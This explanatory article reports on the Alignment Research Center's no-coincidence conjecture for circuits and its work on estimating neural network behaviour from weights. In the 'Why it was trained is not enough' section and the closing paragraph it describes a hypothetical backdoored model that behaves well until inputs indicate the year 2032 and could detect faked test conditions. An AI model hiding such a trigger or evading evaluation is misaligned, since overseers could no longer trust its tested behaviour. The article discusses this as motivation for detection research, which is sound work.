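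### Complexity instead of taste

Hilton says the center hopes to replace mathematicians' taste with "the complexity of the statement", measured in bits of description as before, to tell striking patterns from contrived ones. For example, 10 bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each ought to occur 1 percent of the time, about ten should occur by luck, and those ten need no explanation.

In the conjecture, the circuit has to be specified, which takes about 186,000 bits for 8,000 gates. The probability that P holds by chance is about one in 2^1,500,000, so P would be surprising however the circuit was chosen. The conjecture also answers the objection that someone may have picked the pattern after seeing it, because it fixes one property in advance for all circuits, although the center's choice of P was still a matter of taste.

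Hilton was replying to a critic who thinks that most truths about computation have no explanation beyond what happens when the program runs. Suppose an arbitrary program described by 15,000 bits is still running after 15,000 steps and in fact never stops. The critic sees no reason to expect a neat explanation. Hilton could agree about many such cases, since thousands of bits of description leave a lot of room for luck. The two disagree about cases that remain improbable even after allowing for that luck.

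### What the verifier accepts

The accepted advice makes P less surprising but doesn't necessarily prove it, so it most resembles the heuristic arguments that number theorists rely on. The verifier may accept a circuit that doesn't have P. The advice need not mean anything to a person, because it can be a long string in whatever code the verifier reads.

Neyman's example is a circuit that leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the other 2n like a random permutation. Among inputs that end in n zeros, only 2^n different settings reach the scrambled part. Each produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so on average one setting does, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The verifier has to accept the 37 percent of these circuits that have P. The only explanation for P in these circuits may be that the first n wires are unchanged, in which case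 the verifier will accept the other 63 percent too. Circuits that leave the first n wires unchanged are rare enough that the verifier can accept all of them and still reject 99 percent of random circuits.

This allowance lets some very thin reasons count. One example comes from the earlier pattern that 1141y² + 1 is not a square for any positive y up to 10^25. The center's post gives a recipe for turning such a yes-or-no question into a reversible circuit. The circuit splits its input into three blocks of n bits, reads the first block as y, and flips every bit of the third block unless y is positive and 1141y² + 1 is a square. A hit then exists exactly when some positive n-bit y makes 1141y² + 1 a square. With 84-bit numbers the circuit has P, because the first solution is larger than any of them.

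A number theorist would explain this using the long continued fraction of √1141. The verifier could check only that the circuit follows the recipe. Hardly any random circuit does, so it could accept all circuits that do, including those for questions where the answer is sometimes yes. Under the conjecture, then, a reason only has to show that a circuit is non-random in a way that *could* give it P. Hilton confirms that the verifier may be this crude. It could begin by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit whose proportions are unusual.

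Neyman concedes in his post that the conjecture is weaker than the claim the center cares about, which is that a circuit's internal structure explains its surprising properties. He also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

In other respects the conjecture is stronger than Gowers's principle. Gowers lets each coincidence have its own kind of reason, and mathematicians may have to invent new concepts to state it, as they did for moonshine. The conjecture requires a single fixed verifier that can check the reasons for every circuit. A critic in the discussion of the post argued that no fixed system could do this. Kurt Gödel showed that any formal system of proof has short true statements whose proofs are enormously long, and the critic expects the same of any system of heuristic arguments.

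The verifier's crudeness partly protects the principle from counterexamples. The natural way to build a troublesome circuit is to have it search for something that the verifier's own rules cannot rule out. Such a circuit would probably look very different from a random one, and the verifier could accept it for that reason alone. The critic would need a circuit that has P, but not by luck, and has no nonrandom feature that a short hint could expose.

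Cryptography is a likelier source of such circuits, because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. But the advice could include the original program and the random choices made in scrambling it. The verifier could then repeat the scrambling, check that the result matches the circuit, and look for structure in the original. Hidden structure therefore makes the advice hard to find, but it is much less of a problem for the conjecture.

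The conjecture also limits how long a reason can be. Neyman suspects the advice never needs to be much longer than the circuit's description. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), he argues that an object whose structure took much longer to describe than the object itself would be an outrageous coincidence. This argument uses the principle to support a stronger form of it, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts both.

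### Is it true?

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, instead of 99 percent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "yes" answers to a type of question have short checkable evidence, "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists and the center's researchers think this claim is false. The researchers also guess that nobody can prove even their weaker conjecture from the standard axioms of set theory, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has P by luck.

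Hilton uses the example of a long random string of bits to explain why the missing 1 percent matters so much. Such a string will almost certainly have close to half 0s and no long run of alternating 0s and 1s, but a few strings are exceptions. A verifier that is allowed to make mistakes about a few circuits can rely on regularities like these.

The figure of 99 percent has no special importance. Neyman calls it "a kind-of lazy way" to avoid the details, and suspects that it could be replaced by all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. A higher figure would require a more discriminating verifier, which would eliminate some of the thin reasons. The computer scientist Glauber De Bona proved a conditional result of this kind in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). He shows that if some verifier rejects 99 percent of the random circuits that lack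 P, others can reject any fraction short of 100 percent. The proof repeatedly translates the verifier's mistakes into new circuits and checks those as well. It assumes that the translation does not always turn a mistake into another mistake. De Bona finds this assumption reasonable, but Hilton sees no particular reason to believe it. The verifier's running time may also grow very quickly as the permitted fraction of mistakes shrinks.

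Refuting the conjecture would be at least as hard as proving that P and NP differ. If NP equalled coNP, there would be a verifier that accepted exactly the circuits with property P, and since those circuits are rare, the conjecture would hold. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which implies that P and NP differ.

Nobody can refute it by exhibiting a family of counterexamples, either. That would require a proof that every circuit in the family has P. The proof has a fixed length, so a verifier that accepts proofs could use it as advice for every circuit in the family. Neyman replies that someone could still refute it indirectly, by showing, without identifying the circuit, that every verifier fails on some circuit.

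The conjecture is precise enough that it could be false, but anyone is unlikely to settle it soon. Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false, and De Bona leans the same way. Nobody appears to have published a proof, refutation or revision of it by early December 2026. The center had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time before publishing it, and has since concentrated on a related principle about estimating the behaviour of neural networks.

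The Alignment Research Center still holds the underlying belief. Michael Winer restates it in the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), using the example of a random reversible circuit that turns out to leave every input unchanged. He suspects the best way to communicate a circuit's structure is to compress the circuit into a short description of a process that would produce it. But he says the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

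## From circuits to neural networks

The Alignment Research Center studies circuits because it hopes to explain neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and puts each sum through a simple fixed function, the activation function. The weights start random. Training runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. A large language model has billions of weights, all set by training rather than by people.

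When the Alignment Research Center published its circuit conjecture, it also gave its grounds for expecting trained networks to have explanations. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. A trained network predicts far better than a random one, which is an outrageous coincidence under a random model.
2. Outrageous coincidences have reasons.
3. The reason for this one lies in the network's internal structure, and a compact description could capture it.
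4. Researchers can find that description and use it, for instance to estimate how often the network fails in rare ways or to flag unusual behaviour.

The circuit conjecture could support only the middle of this argument, because it is about whether short evidence exists, not whether anyone can find it. Still, the center wrote that refuting the conjecture might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

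### Why "it was trained" is not enough

Suppose a network correctly labels all of its million training photographs as cats or dogs. Guessing would do this with probability 2^(−1,000,000). As with circuits, we have to multiply this by the number of possible networks. If the network has 10,000 weights of 16 bits each, there are 2^160,000 possible networks, and the expected number that succeed by luck is 2^(−840,000). With 100,000 weights, there are 2^1,600,000 networks, and about 2^600,000 of them should get every label right by luck. So a perfect score on the training photographs would be an outrageous coincidence only if the network is small compared with its data. Success on new photographs is harder to attribute to luck, because the training never used them.

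The network predicts well because training selected its weights for low loss. This is a good reason by the standard used so far, since it makes the low loss expected. Press's program similarly selected formulas for closeness to π, and nobody needs a deeper explanation of why they are close.

But training makes a low loss equally expected regardless of how the network achieves it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves as its developers want until its input indicates that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. On examples from before 2032, this model could have the same loss as a harmless one. Pointing to training explains the low loss of both models but doesn't help anyone tell them apart, whereas an account of the calculation inside the model might. Testers could try to simulate 2032 by changing the dates on newspaper articles,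 but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit.

An explanation in a network's weights could also predict new cases, just as the single calculation covered all the calculator numbers. The center wants such predictions for inputs that nobody has tried.

### What could replace naturalness

Gowers's principle is about natural statements, and "the network with these ten billion weights predicts text well" is a very artificial one. The principle is based on experience with cases such as moonshine, where there were no arbitrary constants to adjust, so that experience gives little direct support to a claim about trained networks.

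Counting bits is the simplest replacement. In the photograph example, subtracting every bit of the network's weights still left 840,000 bits of surprise. On this measure, any statement qualifies, however contrived, if it is improbable enough to outweigh its length. However, counting bits doesn't show what a reason would look like.

Michael Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, suggests a measure called sophistication. A long string of random bits has no short description, but "it's random" covers everything important about it. Sophistication leaves out the random part, and is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. A reason for a network's behaviour would then describe a family of networks that nearly all have that behaviour, and the remaining arbitrary constants would only pick out one member of the family.

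The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A crude argument suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. For a random function on 2^100 inputs, a gap of one percentage point is about 22 trillion standard deviations. If only the first ten input bits affect the output, however, the circuit has just 1,024 independent values, and the gap is only 0.64 standard deviations. The fact that only ten bits matter is then a complete explanation, because a gap that small can be put down to chance. The theta identity similarly reduced the surprise in e^π − π to about one in ten.

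Winer's other example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and one random seed determine every weight, so this large set of arbitrary constants has a very short description. But getting the weights from that description means repeating the whole training. Winer wonders whether the right kind of explanation is a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run, though he calls these thoughts "half-baked".

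Suppose a training procedure tries an enormous number of random networks and keeps the one whose average output happens to be furthest from one half. That average would look outrageous, but nothing in the network's structure would account for it. The center accepts this, and says an explanation could report that the procedure picked an unusually unlucky network, even though nobody could verify this from the weights. Real training adjusts weights gradually instead of drawing networks at random, but it is still a search, and no one knows how much of a network's success is luck of this sort.

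### Writing the reason down

The center would accept an explanation about as long as the list of weights. It doesn't expect people to understand the explanation, but an algorithm has to be able to use it. Such an explanation could be a reason in the same sense that 76,000 lines of code might contain the reason for the Riemann hypothesis. Deliberate scrambling could hide a network's structure, as it could a circuit's, so the center plans to record the structure during training instead of recovering it afterwards.

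There are few worked cases so far. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed. Their failure is only weak evidence that no compact explanation exists, but much better evidence that such explanations are hard to find, even for networks millions of times smaller than commercial models.

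### Which random networks behave randomly

Calling a network's behaviour a coincidence requires a random model under which that behaviour is unlikely. For circuits, the model was a random permutation. The natural counterpart for neural networks is a network with random weights, but this works only if such a network gives unrelated outputs for different inputs. The center's early attempts with ordinary circuits failed because the outputs for different inputs were related.

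Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when random networks avoid the problem. They follow two inputs through the layers and track the correlation k between the resulting weighted sums. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the correlation at the next layer is

C(k) = (average of σ(x)σ(y)) / (average of σ(x)²),

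where σ is the activation function and x and y are draws from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian) with correlation k. If k is 0, then x and y are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and C(0) is the square of σ's average divided by the average of its square. This is zero exactly when σ averages zero over the bell curve.

The most familiar activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Its average is 1/√(2π) and its average square is 1/2, so C(0) = 1/π. Two unrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, and further layers push it towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes the average zero and reverses the trend. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

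| Layers | ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The activation function must also be nonlinear, because multiplying the input by a constant leaves every correlation unchanged. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero. The S-shaped function tanh and shifted ReLU meet both conditions, while plain ReLU and its smoother relative GeLU do not average zero. The outputs of a deep random ReLU network are nearly the same, so a property they all share would not be a coincidence.

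The result relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. The remaining effects shrink in inverse proportion to the width, but they can grow with depth, so Dunbar and Aaronson assume a width that grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each extra layer required only 1.5 times the width, a network of 100 layers would need a width of about 4 × 10^17. Even then, the leftover dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of the width, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

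Dunbar and Aaronson go on to propose a version of the circuit conjecture for neural networks. For a tanh network with n inputs and n outputs, the coincidence is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The verifier has to meet the same two conditions as for circuits. They are agnostic about whether any verifier can.

No verifier can do this as the conjecture is worded, because the property is not rare. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(−n), so a random network has on average just one such input. If the outputs are independent, about 37 percent of random networks have none, and a verifier that accepts all of those cannot reject 99 percent of random networks. The center's circuits avoid this problem because they have 2^(2n) relevant inputs for n output bits. Requiring only the first n/2 outputs to be negative seems to fix the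 conjecture in the same way. A random network should then have 2^(n/2) such inputs on average, and the chance that it has none is about e^(−2^(n/2)).

The repaired property would test whether improbable facts about networks are reflected in their weights, as P does for circuits. Even after the repair, it has nothing to do with how well a network predicts.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the center turned to a goal that is easier to measure. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by sampling, that is, by running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. The matching sampling principle holds that an algorithm working from the weights and a suitable explanation should be able to do at least as well with the same amount of computing.

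Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 10^18 samples to see the catastrophe even once. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results.

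The center requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the term, but roughly, the algorithm must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network with 2^n possible inputs outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, and a crude argument predicts an average of 0, sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further explanation of the outputs would change the prediction only for those hundred inputs, and estimate 100/2^n.

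This looks perverse, and it makes the principle depend on reasons existing. If the network always outputs 1, sampling reveals this almost at once, so a mechanistic algorithm can match it only if there is a short explanation to give the algorithm. The principle therefore includes much of what Gowers's principle claims, but it replaces the question of what counts as a reason with whether the reason improves an estimate.

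The center's first version allowed an explanation that just stated the answer. The current version requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the same network, and there are too many possible questions for the explanation to list the answers. Another version requires a program that builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training itself. This would be necessary in practice, because an explanation that takes too long to find would be useless.

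The principle requires only that mechanistic algorithms match sampling, and a natural stronger version has been disproved. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the cumulative squared error of sampling is infinite. The center's researchers had conjectured that some mechanistic algorithm always keeps this total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that the conjecture is true for several kinds of problem but false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. This result does not refute the original principle, which will be hard to refute as long as "mechanistic" has no definition.

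### Wide random networks

The best result for neural networks so far is from May 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take one particular network with random weights and estimate its average output over bell-curve inputs without running it on a single input. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like the one described above.)

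Their method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the distribution of the inputs by its cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them. The simplest cumulants are the averages and the covariances, which measure how pairs of numbers vary together. Higher cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm can calculate exactly how the weighted sums change the cumulants, but for the activation function it uses a series approximation and drops the small terms. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks like 1/n^K as the width n grows.

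To reach a squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of n² operations each. The paper proves that its best algorithm needs about n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, for ε² of at most about 1/n².

The experiments used ReLU networks, with up to 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers (those between input and output) and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as a power of the ratio of depth to width, which would explain this. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time is less clear, because minor steps that the team has not yet optimised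 take up most of that time.

The method does particularly well on rare events. In one test, the event was a number in the last layer exceeding 3, and the algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below one in 5,695. The algorithm's error was still under 30 percent at probabilities a hundred times lower.

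The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the methods still "break down as the depth grows" and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the round that closed on 17 October 2026 used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, again with random weights.

### What changes with training

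A random network contains no coincidence to explain. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, point out that in problems without learned weights, the estimating algorithm needs no explanation. The May result is thus a success for the random model in a case where that model is right, rather like predicting the number of twin primes. It shows that an algorithm can calculate what a typical network does with less computation than sampling needs to measure it. The experiments did not test whether a trained network's departures from typical behaviour have compact reasons.

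Cumulant propagation also depends on the weights being random, because it drops the high-order cumulants, which independent random weights keep small. Training might make them large. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate as training changes the weights, and he expects it to be much harder. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, but they leave this to future work. A small network trained with their estimates to imitate a random one learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

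The center has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. The explanation for such a network would consist of tables of numbers that a program could compute during training. That solves half of the problem. The other half is summing an infinite series built from those tables, and as of November 2025 the center had only partial results on this.

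Experiments on trained language models have so far favoured importance sampling over methods that use the model's internals. Hilton's 2025 talk describes tests on models of one to four layers, where the rare event was that a particular word, such as "tree", became the model's top prediction. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method had a budget of about 100,000 runs. The methods that used internals beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for having done so. The best internal method looked only at the last layer, so these results are weak evidence of what a full explanation could achieve.

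Flagging unusual behaviour is even further off. The hope is that someone who knew why a network normally gets a low loss could notice when it got a good result in some other way, as the 2032 model might while concealing its trigger. Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that the center has mostly put it aside while it works on why networks get low loss at all.
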